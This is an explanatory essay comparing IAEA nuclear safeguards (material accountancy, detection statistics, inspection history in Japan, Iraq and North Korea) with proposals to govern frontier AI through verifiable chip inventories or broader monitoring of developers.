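# Nuclear safeguards as a model for compute governance: a few verifiable indicators or broad monitoring of AI developers

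## What is being compared, and why compute is the candidate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check whether states are keeping their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Compute governance is a newer idea, in which governments would regulate the most capable AI systems through the specialised chips needed to build them. Verifiers in both fields cannot watch everything, so they have to choose what to measure. The IAEA mostly measures nuclear material at selected points. It is an open question whether an AI regime could also rely on a few checks, such as chip inventories and samples of what the chips are running, or would have to monitor a developer's research, code and internal use of models much more broadly.

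Targeted indicators are a small, fixed set of measurements that each bear directly on the prohibited act and that an outsider can verify independently. Broad monitoring means continuously collecting many kinds of information about a developer's work and deciding afterwards what is relevant.

### What the IAEA verifies, and for whom

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system. Its inspectors seek to verify independently that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to NTI's safeguards tutorial, *Treaty Verification*. The agency is small for this job, with about 2,500 employees according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. For 2024 it reported more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of between two and three per site.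 The number varies widely between sites, but at most of them the agency has to rely on measurements that remain valid between visits.

By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA. Most of these states have promised, under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), not to acquire nuclear weapons, and each accepts inspection partly to be sure that the others are keeping that promise. The agency reports its findings to a Board of Governors from 35 member countries, which can refer non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

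IAEA safeguards do not cover all states equally. In India, Israel and Pakistan, they apply only to particular items, and the agency cannot enter every nuclear facility, according to Nuclear Engineering International's report on the 2023 results. The agency also has only partial access in the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. This matters for the comparison with AI because those two countries hold most of the relevant hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Nuclear safeguards developed as a check on states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI regime would have to begin with the states that are ahead in AI. The IAEA offers techniques for doing this but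 little political precedent.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day across many tasks. Building one starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through a neural network and, after each batch, adjusts its weights, the network's internal numbers, so that it predicts the next fragment a little better. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a procedure scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running the model to produce output, whether for a customer or for the developer's own staff.

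These stages overlap, which complicates verification. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce its attempts before they can be scored, and from the outside a chip doing that may look much like a chip answering a customer. Training also includes more than the one big run that ends in a product. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing capacity about evenly between serving users and research and development. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

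Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the total number of operations in a training run, which it treats as a rough proxy for what the model may be able to do, from operations per second, which is the speed of a chip or cluster. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second at low (8-bit) precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a total at which several regulatory proposals would bring in extra scrutiny, would take a single chip about 5 × 10^10 seconds, or 1,600 years. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need just under six days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed, but a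 run of this size still needs a very large cluster to finish in a practical time, so a verifier would look for such clusters and can mostly ignore a university's server room.

In an AI chip of this class, as Epoch AI describes it, the silicon that does the arithmetic sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of wiring that connects them. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres, with networking, cooling and power equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. OpenAI's computing sites had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about what 1.5 million American homes use.

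### Why regulators look at chips

Data and algorithms also go into a model, but both are easy to copy and hard to see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for preferring compute: frontier development needs huge amounts of it, it sits in large installations that are comparatively easy to find, it is measurable, a government can withhold it (unlike a published algorithm), and few companies supply it. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that governing compute can let regulators see what is going on, steer resources towards beneficial work and help enforce prohibitions.

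The most striking of these points is how concentrated manufacturing is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. Its share of all contract chipmaking, a broader measure, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* adds that TSMC controls essentially all the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory, and that three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory.

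How well a verifier can single out AI hardware depends on which stage of this chain it checks. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies, the processor part. A verifier counting packages or memory stacks would therefore count mostly AI hardware, whereas most processor wafers would be for phones and computers.

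Ownership is less concentrated than manufacture, though still lopsided. Epoch AI measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, converting each type of chip by its paper speed. Companies had sold about 20 million of these by the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, on Epoch AI's figures. The leading developers are a different list:

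| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These medians, from Epoch AI's explorer of chip users, add up to 6.1 million, about 38% of the 16 million in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. An inventory of chips would therefore begin with the cloud companies' records and would include a lot of hardware unrelated to frontier models.

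AI chips can be counted, but the public totals are still rough estimates. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have a 90% interval that extends a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each were worth one H100, they would make up a little over 2% of the world stock, which is far too little to show up in totals this imprecise but enough for one or two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026. A regime would therefore need serial numbers and inspections rather than market research.

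The concentration may not last either. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest (2-nanometre) generation to market in early 2026, before TSMC did (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*, 2026). Those were processors for computers and phones, so an effect on AI chips is still only possible.

A deeper uncertainty is whether compute will still be needed in such quantities. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumes that progress will continue to come substantially from more computing power, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Algorithms have been improving all along, and much of what follows about thresholds depends on how far this has already weakened the case.

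### What "narrow" can mean

People who argue over narrow and broad monitoring often have different quantities in mind. They may mean how many kinds of thing a verifier watches, how much data it collects on each, or how much of the developer's secret information that data reveals.

A camera on one door of a nuclear plant produces a mass of footage. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing volume of surveillance data as a strain on the IAEA's resources, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built a tool that can reduce the number of events inspectors need to review manually over six months from 700 to 11. Yet six months of footage of a door reveals almost nothing about the process behind it. By contrast, a developer that hands over its model's weights makes only one delivery of one item, but that item is a copy of the most valuable thing it owns.

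Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem before. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed by a single number, the number of on-site inspections each year. The dispute was about exposure as well as the amount of checking, because Moscow regarded inspection as a cover for espionage.

For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips. These would record energy use and communication patterns over time, but could not verify what the chips were computing. Like the camera, they would collect a lot of data of only a few kinds and expose little sensitive information. The board also warns that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, so limiting monitoring to a few indicators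 does not guarantee confidentiality.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists 24 IAEA verification tools, which draw on what states report, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as the press and trade data. The system stays focused because these tools serve to establish where nuclear material is and what a state is doing with it, which usually doesn't require reading a physicist's notebooks.

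### The quarrel over the nuclear analogy

Researchers have written a good deal about whether any of this applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

One camp treats advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Belfield, for example, proposes an international agency to set standards and carry out inspections, backed by an agreement to deny advanced chips to states outside the scheme. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use control of the hardware to halt all large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation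 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also in this camp, would track chips and verify their use, but would also ban certain research and check compliance with that ban separately.

Other writers reject the analogy. According to Hatz, they object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that software is intangible, that private firms lead AI development, and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Belfield replies to the second objection that the finished model may be intangible, but the plant used to train it is not. That seems right, but it does not help once somebody has copied the weights, a problem that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge has no direct nuclear parallel.

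*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises the harder objection that safeguards work because there is a material to measure, and AI capabilities have no equivalent. No number of FLOP is close to being a dangerous model in the way that eight kilograms of plutonium is close to being a bomb. Hatz's general reply to the critics is that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear methods will not transfer. This is a fair defence of studying the IAEA, but it does not show that counting chips would work.

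The remaining camp holds that only broad visibility into developers is enough, because the dangerous step may be something a company does with chips it is entitled to own. This camp worries mostly about AI systems that carry out AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes identifying which automated research activities carry severe risks and setting thresholds on them. Applying those thresholds would require some view of the work itself. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks developers to publish information on how far they have automated their research. Neither proposal rules out counting chips as well, but a chip count would not change if a company handed its research over to its own models.

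## How the IAEA draws a conclusion from selected measurements

Safeguards in most NPT states follow a 1972 model agreement known as INFCIRC/153. Under it, the IAEA's task is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities, and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material for weapons, for other explosive devices or "for purposes unknown". In a booklet on its methods, the IAEA (1985) explained that because of this last phrase, the agency does not have to find out what a state did with missing material or show that the state was building a bomb. It also does not have to prove that anything is missing. If inspectors cannot verify that there was no diversion, the Board of Governors can take the matter to the UN Security Council on that ground.

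The agreement is deliberately narrow. On routine inspections, inspectors may access only agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines strategic points as places that together yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. The agency must request only the minimum information it needs and concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which a state could readily make a weapon, doing as little as possible elsewhere. The routine procedures do not cover mines or ore-processing plants.

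Further provisions protect secrets. A state can have inspectors read a sensitive design document on its own premises instead of sending it to the agency. It can also ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without watching the process itself.

Keeping inspectors out of a room can require more monitoring, though. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the arrangement of its machines is a commercial secret. That arrangement is also what inspectors most need to see, because an operator could produce weapons-grade uranium by rearranging the pipework. One option was to close the centrifuge hall to inspectors and surround it with seals and instruments, which the IAEA judged "complex, costly and intrusive". The agency and several member states developed a plan to admit inspectors for brief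 visits at short notice, up to twelve times a year, instead of keeping permanent sensors around the hall.

### An amount and a deadline

The IAEA uses two numbers to turn the legal objective into a work plan. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA glossary, and the detection goals come from Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and about 4% of the uranium in typical power-reactor fuel.

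| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
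| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The quantity determines how small a loss the measurements must be able to detect, and the time determines how often they are needed. A factory working with 4% uranium would have to lose 1,875 kg of it to be missing a significant quantity, and inspectors have a year to detect the loss. In a plutonium store, they have a month to detect a loss of 8 kg.

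The IAEA wrote in 1985 that both numbers rested on "technico-political judgement and consensus", not on physics alone. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed with substitute materials and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The detection goals are looser, because the agency wants detection time to match conversion time only in order of magnitude. A state that diverted plutonium metal could therefore finish its bomb components in ten days, while inspectors have a month to detect the diversion. The IAEA may extend the deadlines for states that have an Additional Protocol and where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

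### One inspection cycle

The IAEA plans its checks by assuming that diversion is possible in every country and asking what traces it would leave. It compares this to airport security, where staff treat any bag as if it might hold a prohibited item, without suspecting a particular passenger. At a power reactor, for instance, an operator could take a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) from the store and leave a dummy in its place, which a radiation measurement would expose. The operator could instead fill the gap with a genuine assembly borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection. To detect that, inspectors would have to visit both plants at once.

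The whole cycle is easiest to follow at a factory that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The uranium arrives in steel cylinders as a solid fluoride. Workers convert it to oxide powder, press the powder into pellets, load the pellets into rods and group the rods into assemblies. Before the first cylinder arrives, the state sends the IAEA a description of the plant, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches it. The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where it is possible to measure all the material that enters, leaves or is inside. The factory in the IAEA's example has three, one for the cylinders, one for the processing lines and one for finished rods and assemblies. Inside these areas and at the borders between them, the agency chooses key measurement points, where the material is in a form that can be weighed or analysed.

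The operator calculates how much nuclear material should be on site, called the book inventory, by starting from the last full stocktaking, adding each receipt and subtracting each shipment. The state reports these changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. The agency keeps a parallel set of accounts, and during visits its inspectors compare the operator's ledger with the supporting documents and the state's reports.

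A consistent ledger may still be false, so the operator takes a physical inventory once or twice a year. It usually stops production for a few days, cleans out the lines, gathers the material at the measurement points, tags all of it and gives inspectors an itemised list. Inspectors count the items and test a random sample. A quick radiation reading shows whether a drum's contents roughly match its label. Weighing and chemical analysis, some of it in the agency's own laboratory, measure the amount precisely.

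An invented example shows how random sampling works and why inspectors need both tests. Suppose a store holds 100 drums, each containing 1 kg of plutonium. A thief who empties whole drums has to replace eight of them with dummies to get a significant quantity. An inspector who tests 30 drums at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one dummy. If each drum held more plutonium, the thief would need fewer dummies, and the inspector would have to test more drums for the same chance of finding one. A more careful thief would take 80 g from every drum. A rough radiation reading might well miss an 8% shortfall, and only precise measurement would reveal it.

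Repeating all this on every visit would be slow, so inspectors use seals. After measuring a cylinder, an inspector attaches a seal that shows whether anybody has opened the cylinder, and on the next visit checks the seal instead of the contents. Cameras cover places where material moves, such as the pond in which a reactor's spent fuel cools. These devices protect continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets the agency rely on an earlier measurement. If a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer trust the earlier measurement and have to make it again, though the break does not prove theft. For this reason INFCIRC/153 treats containment and surveillance, as such devices are collectively known, as a complement to the more fundamental measure of material accountancy.

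After the physical inventory, the IAEA sends the state a statement for each material balance area, giving the amount of material unaccounted for. Most anomalies have innocent causes such as recording mistakes, and inspectors pursue each one until they can explain it. If none remains unexplained, the agency concludes that no diversion of the kinds it considered took place. It infers this from the absence of traces, so the conclusion depends on whether the planners thought of the right diversions and whether the measurements were sensitive enough to detect them.

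### The balance and its error

The sensitivity of the accounts depends on one equation, which the IAEA applies to each material balance area over the period between two physical inventories:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If an area starts with 500 kg, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, the books show 600 kg. If the operator then measures 597 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means the operator measured more material than the books show.

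At plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powders or liquids, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to differ from zero even when everyone is honest. Every weighing and analysis has some error, powder sticks inside equipment, and some material leaves in waste that is hard to measure. Inspectors therefore check whether the MUF is larger than these causes would explain. A state might try to steal amounts small enough to pass for measurement error, which the agency calls diversion into MUF.

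Figures from Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, illustrate how much room such a state would have (quoted in Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*). A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. If a plant takes in 800 tonnes of fuel a year and about 1% of that is plutonium, it handles some 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% uncertainty in that amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

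Suppose that the yearly balance has a standard error of 80 kg and that the errors are normally distributed. For planning, the IAEA uses a false alarm probability below 5% and a detection probability of 90–95%. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors have to set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. But if exactly 132 kg is missing, measurement error will push the result below the threshold as often as above it, so the chance of an alarm is only 50%. The chance reaches 95% only when the true loss is another 1.645 standard errors larger, which makes it 3.29 standard errors, or 263 kg. In Lyman's general formula, the smallest loss that the accounts can be expected to reveal is 3.29 times the relative uncertainty times the throughput between inventories.

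| Plutonium actually missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

In this illustration, the theft of one bomb's worth hardly changes the chance of an alarm.

Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the agency should accept more false alarms, as travellers have done at airports since 2001. That would help detect large thefts but would do very little for small ones. Even if the alarm threshold were low enough to cause a false alarm in one out of five years without a theft, the chance of detecting an 8 kg theft would rise only to 23%. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the detection system or switch it off. To detect an 8 kg theft with the original detection and false-alarm probabilities, the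 plant would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput, less than a thirtieth of the 1% assumed here.

A fixed detection goal is harder to meet at larger plants because the measurement error grows with the size of the plant. A factory that turns 500 tonnes of 4% uranium a year into reactor fuel handles 20,000 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3% for such factories, so the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect is just under 200 kg, or 2.6 significant quantities. A factory a quarter of the size would meet the goal of one significant quantity. This fits what the IAEA reported in 1985, when the goal was one significant quantity or less at most of the uranium fuel factories it inspected and up to a few at the largest. Accounting alone works tolerably well for most of the nuclear industry but fails at large plutonium plants,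 which also handle the most dangerous material.

### Measurements at real plants

For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA still lists an expected uncertainty of 1%, a figure based on operating experience up to the 1970s. Marvin Miller of MIT used it in 1990 to calculate that about 246 kg would have to disappear from Rokkasho in a year before the accounts would reliably show it. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an overall uncertainty of 0.7–0.8% would leave the plant far from the goal of one significant quantity. By the formula above, the smallest loss the accounts would reliably show would still be between 184 and 211 kg. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 4% for stored scrap and 25% for stored waste, which are harder to measure than the plutonium solution in a tank.

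Kuperman and colleagues compiled the record of plants safeguarded by the IAEA or by Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, which had the same detection deadlines. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled it. By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator could measure the residue without opening the boxes, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced in late 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg, though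 still not below 8 kg.

Japan admitted in 2003 that, over the lifetime of an older reprocessing plant in Tokai, it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it had estimated was in the fuel delivered there. That was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later the government reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel. Critics doubt that anybody could know these amounts so precisely, because instruments measure plutonium in waste poorly.

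The leak at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, is the closest thing to a real test, because a large amount of material did leave the accounted flow. In 2004, a pipe began to leak that fed one of the tanks where the operator measured incoming material. By the time the leak was found in spring 2005, 83 cubic metres of solution had escaped inside the plant, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or almost 24 significant quantities. Lyman notes that the plant's safeguards department saw the first sign of the leak, an unexpected difference between the amounts shipped to the plant and received there, while several safety detectors were out of order. But this happened eight months after the leak began, and the deadline for detecting a loss of separated plutonium is one month.

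None of these cases turned out to be a diversion, and the IAEA has never accused Japan of intending one. The two critical papers are not independent, since Lyman is an author of both and both build on Miller's work. Most of their figures are more than twelve years old. Still, the central claim depends little on these papers, because it follows from the IAEA's own uncertainty figures and its own definition of a significant quantity. The cases also show how long a discrepancy can last, which the formula leaves out. At the Tokai fuel factory, the operator took more than two years after the public disclosure to reduce the discrepancy.

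The IAEA answered part of this criticism in advance. In a 1985 booklet, it argued that safeguards do not fail just because the target is above one significant quantity, since inspectors still have some chance of detecting a smaller theft. That is true, but for a plant like the one in the illustration, yearly accounts alone would detect such a theft at a rate close to the false alarm rate. The better reply is that inspectors do not have to rely on one balance a year.

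If the plant in the illustration closed its balance every week, each balance would cover about 154 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. A theft of just over 5 kg within a week would then have a 95% chance of being detected. Miller similarly concluded that weekly inventories could detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, as Kuperman and colleagues point out. Frequent balances, usually called near-real-time accountancy, therefore have to include estimates of the plutonium inside running equipment. One system installed at Rokkasho for such measurements had an uncertainty of 6%.

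Frequent balances are also weaker against slow theft. A thief who took 150 g a week would have nearly 8 kg after a year, but would never shift a weekly balance by more than a tenth of its standard error. Adding up the 52 balances helps if their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel. The standard error for the year would then be about 11 kg, and a loss of 37 kg would show. If instead a badly calibrated tank reads slightly high every week, the errors accumulate and the standard error for the year rises back towards 80 kg. In 2001, THORP's operator and Euratom had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational, but after the leak the operator said its accounting system was not designed to track material in that way.

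The remaining replies rely on watching the process. Inspectors can follow instrument readings from tanks, and operators have put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the route fuel takes into the cell where machines chop it up. If material can leave only through a few monitored openings, a large uncertainty in the balance matters less. But a reprocessing plant has many pipes, valves and pumps, most of them behind thick shielding, and seals and cameras cannot cover them all. Johnson also recommended short-notice inspections, which Kuperman and colleagues say were not yet in use at Rokkasho in 2014.

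These measures surely make theft harder than the table of alarm probabilities suggests, but it is difficult to say by how much. In 1985 the IAEA acknowledged that it had no way to express the effectiveness of safeguards as a well-defined number. For a large plutonium plant, the agency's conclusion combines a weak statistical test with a judgement about seals, cameras and the operator's behaviour. That judgement depends on cooperation. When inspectors came to Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. Brazil said these protected proprietary technology, and the two sides took months to agree on access.

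### Fuel assemblies and other countable items

Much of this difficulty disappears when the material comes in countable items. At most reactors and fuel stores, the nuclear material stays inside sealed assemblies from arrival to departure, so inspectors can count the assemblies. The IAEA glossary states that MUF in such places should be zero and that any other result indicates a problem. An accounting mistake is the most likely explanation, but someone has to find it because the discrepancy cannot be attributed to measurement error.

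Seals and cameras also work well at an ordinary power reactor. The reactor runs for twelve to eighteen months at a time with its fuel inside a closed vessel that inspectors can seal. Spent fuel goes to a pond monitored by cameras, and removing it takes a large, heavy container that is easy to see on film. According to Lyman, about two spent assemblies of a common type contain a significant quantity of plutonium. A thief would need to remove only about that many, but each is several metres long and intensely radioactive.

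The IAEA's example inspection plans from 1985 show how much the workload varies by type of facility. A power reactor needed six routine inspections a year, taking 11 to 17 person-days in total, plus extra visits when the operator shipped spent fuel. A medium-sized reprocessing plant needed about 850 person-days, of which 750 were for continuous inspection while the plant was running, so even a short list of measurement points can require inspectors on site day and night. The legal limits also differ. INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspection of a reactor at 50 person-days a year. For plants handling plutonium, the cap is normally 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms, or about 1,300 person-days for a plant processing two tonnes a year.

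Counting establishes the number of objects but reveals little about their contents. Inspectors read the serial numbers engraved on fuel assemblies, but where an operator can easily take an assembly apart and exchange its rods, the IAEA does not regard the number as reliable identification and applies more detailed accounting. Inspectors also use radiation measurements to detect dummies. The amount of plutonium in a spent assembly is known only by calculation until a reprocessing plant dissolves the assembly, so a discrepancy like the 206 kg at Tokai can arise even if no assembly is lost on the way to the plant.

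AI chips have serial numbers, so an inventory of them should balance exactly, as it does for fuel assemblies. The computations that run on them are harder to count, so a verifier may have to rely on estimates with error margins.

### How much data a few points produce

A camera over a fuel pond only needs to show whether anything moved that should not have, but somebody still has to review the footage. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes how Euratom inspectors do this in a video review room in Luxembourg. The EU's roughly 100 nuclear power plants and many other nuclear installations together produce thousands of hours of footage for review. In the 1980s, inspectors checked films for the appearance and disappearance of spent-fuel containers and compared what they saw with the operator's records. The task has changed little since then, but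 inspectors now have far more footage to review.

The review tool mentioned earlier does the first pass through the footage. Inspectors train a model to recognise periods when relevant activity may have occurred, then review only those periods, which is how the tool reduced 700 events to 11. The initial training is quick and uses little data, partly because of the security rules for such footage. Each model is then tested with inspectors for a long period before they rely on it, and they make the final decisions themselves. Euratom is now introducing the tool at installations across the EU.

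The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still detects everything that matters, but gives no rate of missed events. For safeguards, that rate is more important than the 98% reduction in work. A diversion would be very rare, the operator might stage it to look routine, and the ordinary footage used to train the model may include nothing like it. Inspectors could measure part of this risk by continuing to review a random share of the discarded footage by hand.

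## What material accounting missed, and what was added

Material accountancy starts from what a state declares. If the state has an undeclared stock of uranium, that stock is missing from the opening balance, the receipts, the shipments and the physical inventory. The material unaccounted for (MUF) can therefore be zero even if the state is building a bomb.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, and the fuel there matched the accounting records. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq later built larger undeclared plants elsewhere. The main one, at Tarmiya, used powerful magnets to separate uranium-235, a method the United States had used in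 the Second World War and then abandoned. Some of the uranium came from an Iraqi phosphate works, which was outside routine safeguards.

The IAEA learned how large Iraq's secret nuclear programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. The inspectors accounted for the declared highly enriched fuel, so Iraq's records of that fuel had been correct, but those records had never covered the secret programme.

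After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared, inspected fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could raise the alarm. Bombing in January 1991 ended the attempt. Material accounting would probably have revealed the loss at the next inspection, but inspections were six months apart, so that might have been too late.

In North Korea, measurement itself exposed the false declaration. The country's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and in its first report to the IAEA it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, all from one round of reprocessing in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste, and dust from surfaces in the plant.

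The amount of americium in a plutonium sample shows when the plutonium was separated. Reprocessing removes almost all the americium, which then builds up again as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into it with a half-life of about 14 years. Roughly 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 13% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium at once, every sample should have given the same date. The samples instead indicated reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the waste did not match the plutonium that was supposed to have come from it.

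The analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold hidden waste, and testing the waste might have settled the question. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which its standard agreement allows when the information a state provides is not enough. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council in April.

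A few grams of material were enough to show that the declaration was false. The agency needed photographs from a member state to find out where the rest might be. It then needed access, which it did not get.

### From correct declarations to complete ones

The IAEA did not need a new treaty to start looking for undeclared material, because INFCIRC/153 already covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) traces how the Board came to insist on this. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all such material was under safeguards. In 1993 it said that verifying both the correctness and the completeness of North Korea's first report was essential, and in 1995 it extended that aim to every state with a comprehensive agreement. A declaration is correct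 if the listed material exists in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Accountancy tests correctness well, but on its own it hardly tests completeness.

The agency worked out the changes in Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and two-year schedule. The staff divided the proposals into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new legal authority. The first group took effect from 1995 and included wider access to information, more physical access and better use of technology. The second group became the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997.

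Environmental sampling belongs partly to both groups. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a wall, a bench or a machine, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. The laboratory can measure the proportions of isotopes in a uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, which weighs about six trillionths of a gram. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to no more than 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation. Removing every particle from a building is difficult, so the method can reveal work that stopped before inspectors arrived.

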